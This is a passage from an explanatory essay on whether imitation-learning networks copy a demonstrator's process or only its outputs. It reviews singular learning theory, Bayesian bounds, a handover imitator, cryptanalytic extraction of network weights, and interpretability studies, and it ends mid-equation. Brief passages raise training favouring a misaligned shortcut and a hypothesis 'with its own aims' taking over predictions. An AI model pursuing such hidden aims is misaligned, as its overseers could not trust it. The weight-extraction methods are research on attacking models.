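| 100,000 | 1,230 | 1,151 | True process |
| 1,000,000 | 10,276 | 1,382 | True process |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 80 log n, at about 91,000 examples. The change is abrupt, since another 1,000 examples near that point multiply the odds in favour of the true process by about 9,000.

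Before then, more data can increase the shortcut's lead. Each new example adds about L + λ/n to the free energy, which is 0.01 + 20/n for the shortcut and 100/n for the true process, so the lead grows until about 8,000 examples. This increase in free energy is also the expected loss on the next example. (When L = 0, it is λ/n, the formula that *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives for Bayesian prediction error.) So between 8,000 and 91,000 examples, the posterior stays with the shortcut even though the basin of the true process would give better predictions.

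More data reverse the preference for the shortcut only if they expose its mistakes. Suppose the shortcut matches the demonstrator except on one kind of input, where its KL divergence from the demonstrator is 5. The average loss is 0.01 if these inputs make up 0.2% of the data. If they are one in a million, the preference reverses at about 313 million examples. If they never occur, the loss is 0 and the shortcut's lead, 80 log n, keeps growing with n.

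In an example Hubinger gave on AXRP, developers train a model to reach the end of small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end. They then use it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that heads for the arrow and one that heads for the end do equally well on every training maze, so even a million more such mazes would not distinguish them, though mazes with the arrow elsewhere would.

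In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the free energy formula to argue that training could favour a simple, misaligned solution over a complex, aligned one. They note that most results in singular learning theory concern the Bayesian posterior, and that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. To apply the theory to training, they assume that the solutions SGD favours change over time much as the posterior changes with more examples. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the link between this geometry and gradient descent as a central open question.

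If the assumption holds, networks should learn in stages, from simple and inaccurate solutions to complex and accurate ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies that fit this, in which small language models first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, then structures such as nested brackets. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning and predicts a similar progression. But many theories would predict that networks learn easy things first, so stages alone are weak evidence for this one. A sharper test would be to use measured values of L and λ to predict when a network will switch from one solution to the next.

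### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that it can be misleading to measure the breadth of a minimum by how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. For networks with rectifiers, one can construct another network that computes the same function but whose minimum is as sharp as one likes.

The two-parameter network returns a positive input unchanged both when u = 1 and v = 1 and when u = 100 and v = 0.01. If we add 0.01 to v, the first network multiplies its input by 1.01, while the second multiplies it by 2. The second minimum is therefore much sharper in that direction, although the two original networks compute the same function and so perform equally well on new data.

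One commenter on Hubinger's post noted that Dinh and colleagues had found sharp minima that perform well, but not flat minima that perform badly. The commenter also thought SGD would be unlikely to find such lopsided networks. Hubinger agreed that there were still good arguments for flat minima. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) adds that rescaling whole layers cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because it doesn't change how much more sensitive the loss is to one parameter than to another in the same layer. Other researchers have looked for better definitions of flatness, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

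The objection is strongest against measures of curvature at a single point. The probability P(f) includes every parameter setting that gives the function, so it covers both the balanced network and the lopsided one. P(f) depends on how the parameters are drawn, but in practice developers determine this when they choose the initial values.

Rescaling also leaves the learning coefficient, λ, unchanged. The strip of low-loss settings is about 70 times narrower around the lopsided network, but its width still shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is 1/2 around both networks. The narrower strip adds a constant of about 4, the logarithm of 70, to the free energy. This constant matters less as n grows, but a large network might have many such terms, and with a realistic amount of data they could outweigh a difference in λ.

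### Short programs and broad basins

A separate problem with Hubinger's notion of simplicity is that a program's length depends on the language. A language could have a single instruction that reproduces the demonstrator, so the program for even a very complicated person would be one symbol long. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same function differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between them. That amount is small compared with the length of a program for a very complex function, but it can still change which of two functions is simpler. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a shortcut that is 80 bits shorter than the true process in one language could be longer in the other.

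Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures of complexity on their small network. All were related to probability, but they did not agree perfectly, and the team left open which best captures real-world regularities. The bound is also limited because its constants a and b depend on the network.

A short program can also take many parameters for a network to implement. In the summation example, a programmer can write the loop in a couple of lines and run it a million times. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that an ordinary network, which passes its input once through a series of layers, needs separate parameters for each repetition. Recurrent networks avoid this by reusing the same parameters at every step. A transformer applies the same parameters to every token but still needs separate layers for successive steps, unless it writes intermediate results as text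 and reads them back. So a demonstrator that runs a long loop could be hard for a network to copy even if its program is very short.

Another commenter noted that researchers often use "simple" both for smooth functions, whose output changes gradually with the input, and for functions with short descriptions. A tall square wave takes few words to describe but isn't smooth, because it jumps abruptly. If SGD favours smooth functions, it might not favour the short algorithms in Hubinger's argument.

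*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies the relation between programs and basins using Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A universal machine runs each program by reading its code from a second tape, and Murfet and Troiani let the machine misread each symbol of that code with some probability. These probabilities are continuous parameters, so every program becomes a point in a parameter space, and the loss is also defined at the points around it.

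Murfet and Troiani show that two programs can compute the same function and still sit at differently shaped minima of the loss. If every symbol in a program's code affects the output independently, the loss curves upward in every direction around the program. If a program corrects its own errors as it runs, a single misreading may do no harm, so the loss is flatter around it and its learning coefficient has a lower upper bound. Every program in their setup has a code of the same length, so code length can't explain the difference.

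The bias can therefore act on the process as well as the function. *Patterning* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks: among algorithms with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lowest learning coefficient. The theory does not imply that this is the demonstrator's algorithm. A person's way of solving a problem fits the constraints of a brain, and a different method may have a broader basin in a network's loss landscape.

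### Whether the path matters

Comparing finished solutions by free energy leaves out how hard they are to reach. Gradient descent is greedy, meaning that each step moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from the current position. Suppose a process has ten parts and is useless until all ten are in place. Building the first part doesn't lower the loss, so the gradient doesn't favor building it, however broad the basin around the finished process. A shortcut that improves with every small change is much easier to reach.

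Hubinger's talk describes two extremes of path dependence. When it is low, similar training runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. When it is high, small differences early in training can lead to quite different models, so predicting the result requires considering how many steps a solution needs and how much each step lowers the loss.

Hubinger found evidence for both low and high path dependence. For low path dependence, he cited the agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling, along with grokking, in which a network fits its training data but does poorly on new examples for a long time, then suddenly learns the general rule. On some arithmetic tasks, networks eventually learn the exact algorithm this way. For high path dependence, he cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models behaved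 almost identically on new kinds of test, and others behaved completely differently. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can also succeed or fail by chance. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought either view could well be right.

*Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* suggests that gradient descent can improve two algorithms inside a network at once, so training may not simply move the network from one basin to another. The two algorithms may hardly interfere with each other because the parameter space has so many dimensions. For most of training, someone watching the loss might notice only the worse algorithm while the better one develops alongside it.

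The BERT result is more troubling for imitation. If separate training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently on new inputs, then we can learn little about one imitator from careful tests of another, even when both match the demonstrator on every example.

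## When do matching outputs imply a matching process?

Under certain assumptions, an imitator can be proven to come to match its demonstrator. The most general theorems apply to almost any demonstrator, but they only show that the outputs will match. Theorems showing that the process can also be recovered apply to networks of a known type, and they assume that an experimenter can feed the network any input. Nearly all of these results assume that the model class contains the demonstrator's true function (realizability).

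### A limit on total prediction error

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of candidate programs, each with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that it gives to a sequence of outputs x is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities,

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x).

Suppose that the demonstrator's own program is on the list with prior weight w and gives the sequence a probability of p(x). No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w × p(x), and therefore

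ln[p(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ ln(1/w).

Averaging the left side over the sequences the demonstrator might produce gives the KL divergence for the whole sequence, which is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. So the predictor's total expected error over all time is at most ln(1/w).

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) suggest a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of a program's length. A demonstrator with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which limits the total error to about 693 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Over a million predictions, the average error is less than 0.0007 nats per prediction. For a one-megabyte program, the limit on total error is about 5.5 million nats.

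The logarithmic bound depends on averaging over all the programs. Cohen and colleagues note that if a predictor uses only the most probable program, its error bounds tend to grow with 1/w instead, which is about 10³⁰¹ in the first example. A trained network is a single model, so the smaller bound doesn't automatically apply to it, even if training has a similar bias towards simplicity.

The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur. Take the earlier program that adds the numbers from 1 to n but returns 0 for multiples of 1,001. Suppose the predictor has only two candidates: the true program, with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, and a version without the exception, which has the remaining weight. The predictor makes no errors from 1 to 1,000. At 1,001, it gives the correct answer a probability of about one in a million, which is an error of 13.9 nats. This is exactly ln(1/w), so the bound holds, and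 the predictor is right from then on. But the bound would still hold if the mistake at 1,001 were disastrous.

Even unlimited data cannot separate two programs that always give the same outputs. Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave the observed data, and these probabilities are equal. For example, after checking for multiples of 1,001, one program could add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop and the other could use the formula n(n + 1)/2. If the formula version is 10 bits shorter, it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the loop version and keeps that ratio after a trillion examples. Prediction doesn't require choosing between them, and their weights add up in the bound. Having several ways to compute the demonstrator's function therefore makes prediction easier, but it doesn't show which one the demonstrator uses.

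### Handing control back to the demonstrator

An imitator that acts may do harm before it can learn from a mistake. Most earlier theory assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for environments that never restart. At each step, it does the following:

1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrator by their current weights, which depend on how well each has predicted the demonstrator's past choices.
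2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers set α to some small number.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. With any probability left over, let the demonstrator choose the action, then update the weights.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models. One gives a 70% chance of yes and a 30% chance of no, and the other gives 50% to each. The imitator answers yes 50% of the time, answers no 30% of the time and hands control back the other 20%. It would never hand control back if the models agreed completely, and would always do so if each were certain of a different answer.

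This rule limits harm as long as the true model is among those kept, because the lowest probability for an action then can't exceed the demonstrator's own. If the chance of a handover is θ, handovers add θ times the demonstrator's probability, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. With θ no higher than 1% at each of 100 steps, a disaster is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as under the demonstrator. This assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

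For the scheme to be useful, the true model must stay on the list and handovers must become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the list for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that if there are A possible actions and θₜ is the chance of a handover at step t, then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum over infinitely many steps is finite, so handovers become rarer, though they may never stop. From this, Cohen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that any given event happens while the imitator acts and the true model stays on the list. The limit approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero. It holds however bad the event is, whereas the earlier guarantees they review assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be.

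They tested the method on a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The employee chooses each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client leaves if the recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the correct set. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator handed control back to the employee an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the employee handled about 4% of the requests.

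The theorems guarantee much less than this. If every model starts with the same weight, the right side of the inequality is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the travel agency, which is too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps. Over that many steps, the bound on the probability of a bad event falls below 100% only if the employee would cause the event with a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w disappointing and leave open whether better bounds exist. They also have no general advice on how to estimate w, which designers need to choose α.

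As with ordinary Bayesian prediction, the guarantee covers only the demonstrator's function, not the process that computes it. Two models that always give the same probabilities never cause a handover to collect data that would tell them apart, because no such data exist.

### Reading a network's weights from its outputs

Outputs can reveal the process if the experimenter knows what kind of machine produced them. The best-studied case is a ReLU network, in which each unit applies a rectifier to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

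Consider a network with one input and one rectifier, f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). Its graph is flat until x = 2, then rises with a slope of 6. An experimenter can find this corner from the outputs by calculating f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x), which is zero wherever the graph is straight. At x = 2, with ε = 0.1, it equals 0.6, and dividing by ε gives the change in slope, 6. The experimenter can't tell this network from 6 × max(0, x − 2), which gives the same outputs. If the layer had several rectifiers, their order would also be unknown. But a different order or scale hardly counts as a different process, since the network still combines the same quantities in the same way.

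With more inputs, each corner becomes a boundary between two regions of the input space. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that the boundary of a first-layer rectifier is flat, while the boundary of a later rectifier bends wherever it crosses that of an earlier one. The bends therefore show which layer each rectifier is in, and the size of a bend gives the weight between two rectifiers. The paper proved that querying a fully connected network on chosen inputs can recover its whole structure and the weights and constants of its hidden layers, up to order and scale. The proof requires that the boundaries of any two connected rectifiers cross, and it excludes a set of networks that has zero volume in parameter space. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer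 networks.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated recovering a network's weights from its outputs like breaking a cipher by choosing messages for it to encrypt. Their method finds the first layer's weights from the corners in the network's output, strips that layer off and repeats the attack on the next. They recovered a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy closely matched the original's process as well as its outputs, with no weight wrong by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ and outputs within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the original's on every input in the allowed range.

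Carlini and colleagues made several assumptions. The attacker knows the network's structure, can submit any input and sees the full numerical output, which the network computes with 64-bit precision. Later researchers have removed some of these:

- **Number of rectifiers.** *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the time needed, so that it grows only as a power of the number of rectifiers. Its method recovered the signs of weights in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 rectifiers each.
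- **Numerical outputs.** *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) showed that an attacker who sees only the chosen label can, in theory, still recover the function up to a constant factor.
- **Known structure.** Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the width of each layer, starting from 1, and look for telltale patterns in the recovered weights and outputs when the guess is right. They recovered a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 64 rectifiers in 44 minutes.

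Shen and colleagues still need to know that the network is a fully connected ReLU network, and they leave more complex designs to future work. This knowledge matters because a very different mechanism can produce nearly the same outputs. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, queries can recover the parameters of networks whose units raise their inputs to a power instead of using rectifiers. It then converts the recovered network into a ReLU network with wider layers. The layers need to be roughly 10 times as wide to reduce the average squared error by a factor of 10,000. So someone who can check outputs only to limited precision could mistake one kind of network for the other.

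For some ReLU networks, the outputs leave more undetermined than the order of the neurons and the scale of their weights. In an example from Rolnick and Körding, two ReLUs in consecutive layers are never active together. A small change to the weight between them doesn't affect any output, so no query can reveal the weight's exact value. Such networks occupy a positive volume of parameter space, so they are not rare exceptions.

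A person is much harder to reconstruct from outputs than any of these networks. No known small class of machines contains a person's exact function. Answering three million questions at ten seconds each would take nearly a year without sleep, and the person would change during that time. People's answers also vary, and Rolnick and Körding say that adding noise to a network's outputs is enough to defeat their method.

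### Inputs that never come up

The attacks on ReLU networks depend on choosing inputs very close to a corner, but imitation learning usually has only the inputs the demonstrator happened to encounter. Rolnick and Körding point out that inferring a network from inputs drawn from a fixed distribution is hard in general, although methods exist for some distributions when the network has only one or two layers.

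Handing control back helps with new inputs, where models that agreed on all the old ones may disagree. In the summation example, suppose the imitator keeps both the true program and the version without the exception. They give different answers at 1,001, so the lowest probability they assign to each answer is zero. The imitator therefore always hands control back and avoids the Bayesian predictor's mistake.

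This protection can require the imitator to hand over to the demonstrator many times. If α is small enough to keep a program with an exception at 1,001, it may also be small enough to keep programs with exceptions at 1,002, 1,003 and so on. The imitator then has to hand over at each of these numbers, and each answer eliminates only one candidate. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar extreme case, in which each wrong model disagrees with the true one at a different step. They suggest starting with a long period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, but acknowledge that this barely helps if most of the models behave almost identically during that period. With a larger α, the imitator would hand over less often but might discard the true program before reaching the input that matters.

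### Demonstrators outside the model class

These theorems depend heavily on realizability, the assumption that the model class contains the demonstrator. In *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*, Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) proved that under this assumption DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator says what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, has constant regret. This means that its total loss exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most a fixed amount, however long training lasts. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability throughout, yet they expect some mismatch between any computational model and a real demonstrator. They think it plausible, but have not proved, that their imitator would still avoid disasters if the closest available model did.

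Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a forum exchange that present-day imitators of humans lack realizability, meaning that their hypotheses don't include the process being imitated, because their networks are too small to contain a brain. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she describes her theory of infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse reinforcement learning when one can't assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true environment.

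In the forum exchange, Kosoy added that realizability doesn't require a perfect simulation of the brain. An approximation is enough if its error behaves like random noise. She also warned that having as many parameters as a brain doesn't guarantee this. As networks grow, she expects what she calls "pseudorealizability", where the hypothesis class contains the brain but gives it a very low prior weight w because it is so complex. The Bayesian bound would then hold, but ln(1/w) might be so large that another hypothesis, perhaps one with its own aims, could make most of the predictions for a long time.

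Rohatgi and colleagues worked out how much an imitator can lose when its model class contains only an approximation of the demonstrator. Suppose the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator over whole sequences of H tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which behavioural cloning, even with unlimited data, picks a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε²H, capped at the maximum possible value.

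A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a demonstrator always gives the same 1,000-token answer to any given question, and that only two models are available:

- Model A copies the answer perfectly on 99.9% of questions. On the rest, it gives each correct token a probability of only 10%.
- Model B gives the demonstrator's full answer a probability of 14% on every question.

Model A's average loss is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2.30. Model B's is −ln 0.14, or about 1.97, so training favours B even though A is a far better copy. If the answers were 100 tokens long, A's loss would be 0.23 and training would favour A. The logarithm heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something the demonstrator does, and these penalties add up over a long answer even if such failures are rare.

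Rohatgi and colleagues found a partial remedy for cases where the demonstrator is a model whose probabilities are available, as in distillation. Developers can mix a small share of those probabilities into the student's during training. This stops a single near-zero probability from dominating the loss, but the worst-case error still grows in proportion to H. They prove that no method that sums a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth in every case. The proof uses an artificial problem in which the best model's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2⁻ᴴ, so it doesn't show that ordinary language models are affected to the same extent.

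A different method keeps the error within a constant factor of the best model's. It compares models in pairs by the probability each assigns to whole sequences, and limits how much any one sequence can count. In the example, Model B could gain only a little from the rare questions on which A fails badly, so the method would choose A. But it must find the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large class of models. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to this guarantee in general, even for a simplified kind of language model.

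So the data may be enough to identify the closest available copy even when practical training produces a different one. Even the closest copy may not share the demonstrator's process, since these results concern only the distance between outputs.

### Long computations in a fixed number of layers

Realizability can fail because the demonstrator's computation takes too many steps. A network needs separate layers for successive steps, so one with 100 layers cannot perform a million additions in a row.

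A shallow network could still match the summation program's output when n is a million by using the formula. A correct answer from a single pass would then be evidence against a matching process, because the network can't have run the loop.

Other loops have no known shortcut. Suppose a very short program takes a number, squares it, divides by a large number N and keeps the remainder, then repeats this on the result a million times. Unless you know the factors of N, there is no known way to get the answer without doing the squarings in order, and cryptographers have designed time-delay puzzles that rely on this. If each squaring takes at least one layer, a 100-layer network can't follow the program in one pass, and probably can't match its outputs in any other way. A machine that reliably gave the right answers without the factors would probably have to do a similarly long computation, so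 its outputs would be evidence about its process.

A transformer can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, but the demonstrator's final answers don't show it which ones to write. Developers would have to add the intermediate steps to the examples or use another training method to teach the model to produce useful ones.

A commenter raised the same issue after Kosoy compared the bias of transformers to a prior that favours simple programs. The commenter objected that many very simple programs run too long for a transformer to represent. Kosoy answered that she meant a prior that also limits computing resources, either by excluding slow programs or by giving them less weight. If the prior excludes the demonstrator's program and every faster equivalent, w is zero and ln(1/w) is infinite, so the Bayesian bound guarantees nothing, however short the program is.

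## What do networks learn when the process they imitate is known?

A network with a fixed number of layers can't run a long loop one step at a time, but it may learn a shorter computation that gives the same answers. To see what networks learn, researchers train them to imitate known processes, such as a short program, a simulated solar system or another network. Researchers can then compare the network's outputs with those of the original process on any input, and search inside the network for the process's intermediate steps.

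### Tracking shuffled objects

Suppose someone shuffles three cups 100 times and asks where each one ends up. The obvious program updates the positions after every shuffle, computing 100 arrangements in order. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on this task with either three or five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, kept a tenth for analysis and used the rest to train models to give the arrangement after each shuffle. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

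Tracking five objects is harder than tracking three. It is also more general, because many other tasks, such as evaluating a complicated true-or-false expression, can be rewritten as tracking five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tracking problems into four classes. Tracking five objects falls only in the broadest class, which requires just that the number of states be finite.

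A network that went step by step would need about one layer per shuffle, far more than these models have. But a network could also combine the shuffles with each other. With eight shuffles, one layer can combine 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. The next layer combines the four pairs into two groups of four, and a third layer combines the two groups. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ = 128. This method gives the right answer, but it produces intermediate results, such as the net effect of shuffles 5 to 8, that a program updating the cups one shuffle at a time never computes.

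Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the arrangement from the network's internal activations at each layer. The longest sequence a probe could decode would grow by one shuffle per layer if the network went step by step, and would double with each layer if it combined shuffles in groups. Since a probe shows only that information is present, they also tested whether the network uses it. They changed the first shuffle in a sequence, ran the network on the altered version while restoring some activations from the original run, and checked whether the original answer returned.

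Both tests found evidence of grouping and none of step-by-step tracking. Some models used grouping for the whole problem. The others began with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether an arrangement takes an even or an odd number of two-object swaps to produce. Three cups have six arrangements, three of each parity, so a network can rule out half of them by counting the shuffles with odd parity. In networks with the shortcut, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the network had computed only the parity. Later layers used grouping to choose among the remaining three.

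The attention patterns differed too. In one three-object network with the shortcut, a component attended significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. Among three-object networks without the shortcut, the highest figure was 3.3%.

Networks with the shortcut learned the parity of all 100 arrangements first and the arrangements themselves later. The loss helps explain this order. Guessing among six arrangements gives a loss of 1.79. Learning parity narrows the guess to three arrangements and lowers the loss to 1.10, even before the network can track any cups.

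Two runs that differed only in the order of the training examples could produce different mechanisms. The model's design and starting parameters also mattered, but its size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models usually learned plain grouping if they had already trained on text and the parity shortcut if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome. Models first trained to predict parity alone consistently learned the shortcut, while those first trained on made-up documents in which some shuffles were more common than others always learned plain grouping. Training first on documents made of random shuffles did not have this effect, nor did starting with short sequences and lengthening them.

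Neither type was an exact copy of the original program, which works for sequences of any length. The models gave correct arrangements up to roughly the length they had trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. Models that used plain grouping generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than those that used the shortcut. Models that used the shortcut could still get the parity right at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong.

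Li and colleagues warn that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be using a particular algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated. They also leave open whether language models track events in ordinary text in the same way. The evidence against step-by-step tracking is stronger than the evidence for which algorithm the models use instead.

### Addition on a clock

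Earlier studies of this kind mostly used modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 = 11. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so an experimenter can check a network's entire function.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer that had learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. It places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then adds the angles by means of trigonometric identities such as

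cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb.

The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It does this for several values of w and adds the scores. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. They also found that the network at first relied on memorised training examples while the trigonometric method gradually developed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the parts responsible for this method were in place before performance on new questions suddenly improved.

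Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and argued that similar networks can learn another, which they named the Pizza. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

In the Pizza algorithm, the direction of the midpoint from the centre gives the answer, as if the disc were cut into slices and opposite slices shared a label. This requires only absolute values, which rectifiers compute easily because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer's attention can do.

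The Pizza can't distinguish between the sums of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues looked for this weakness in two networks trained on the 59-hour clock, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. In the constant-attention network, confidence in the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. For one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99.18% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula 75.41%. That network was right only 32.8% of the time when the researchers kept just one of its circles, but 91.4% with three, because circles with different values of w fail on different pairs of numbers.

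*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, then plotted the joint activity of each group of related neurons, with a point for every question. Both networks produced the flat disc expected from the Pizza. According to the researchers, the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their representations together, produced a doughnut shape, which they treat as a member of the same family.

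*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks more abstractly, as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each circle in the network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct answer.

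So the number of algorithms depends partly on how closely one looks, as with the two computers running the same program. On any of these accounts, though, the network doesn't add and then subtract 59. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which the circle appeared.

Researchers found multiplication harder to interpret than addition, because the patterns that had made addition easy to read looked cluttered. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the clutter to the method of analysis. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3²⁺⁴ = 3⁶, which is 1. When researchers looked for patterns in the exponents, the mechanism became clear. So when researchers don't find a neat mechanism, it may only be because they looked for the wrong one.

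### Planets and the law of gravity

Unlike arithmetic, which has a small set of inputs, planetary motion has infinitely many. Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Newton later replaced this process with one that explained the orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, assuming that the planet hadn't moved gave an average squared error about 6,000 times as large as the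 network's.

They then trained the network briefly on new tasks to see how it extrapolated. If it already represented masses, distances and velocities, it should quickly learn any simple quantity that depends on them. They trained it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system from 1% of the true values, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples gave five different laws, and three of them didn't involve distance at all. One was a constant times cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

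The test is well controlled, but a program that searches for formulas always returns one, even if the predictions follow no simple law. The five strange formulas are therefore better evidence that the network's force predictions had no consistent basis than that it contained five laws of its own. Another problem is that the simulated planets had at most 1/500 of their sun's mass, so a planet's own mass hardly affected its path, and the network could not have learned it from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the new training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong law.

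A detail in their appendix complicates the comparison between copy and original. The program that made the data obtained each orbit by solving Kepler's equation,

M = E − e sin E,

where M is an angle that grows steadily with time, e measures how elongated the ellipse is and E gives the planet's place on it. This program calculates where the planet will be at any time without calculating a force. Its orbits obey Newton's law, but an imitator that copied its process would contain ellipses. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats the experiment as the starkest case of a gap between prediction and explanation. It is a weaker case of an imitator departing from its demonstrator's process, because forces were never part of that process.

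In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler experiment in which the process being imitated included forces. Their program computed each orbit of a single planet by applying gravity over many tiny steps. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so their network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. In its representation, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

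What these networks learned depended on how far back they could see. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

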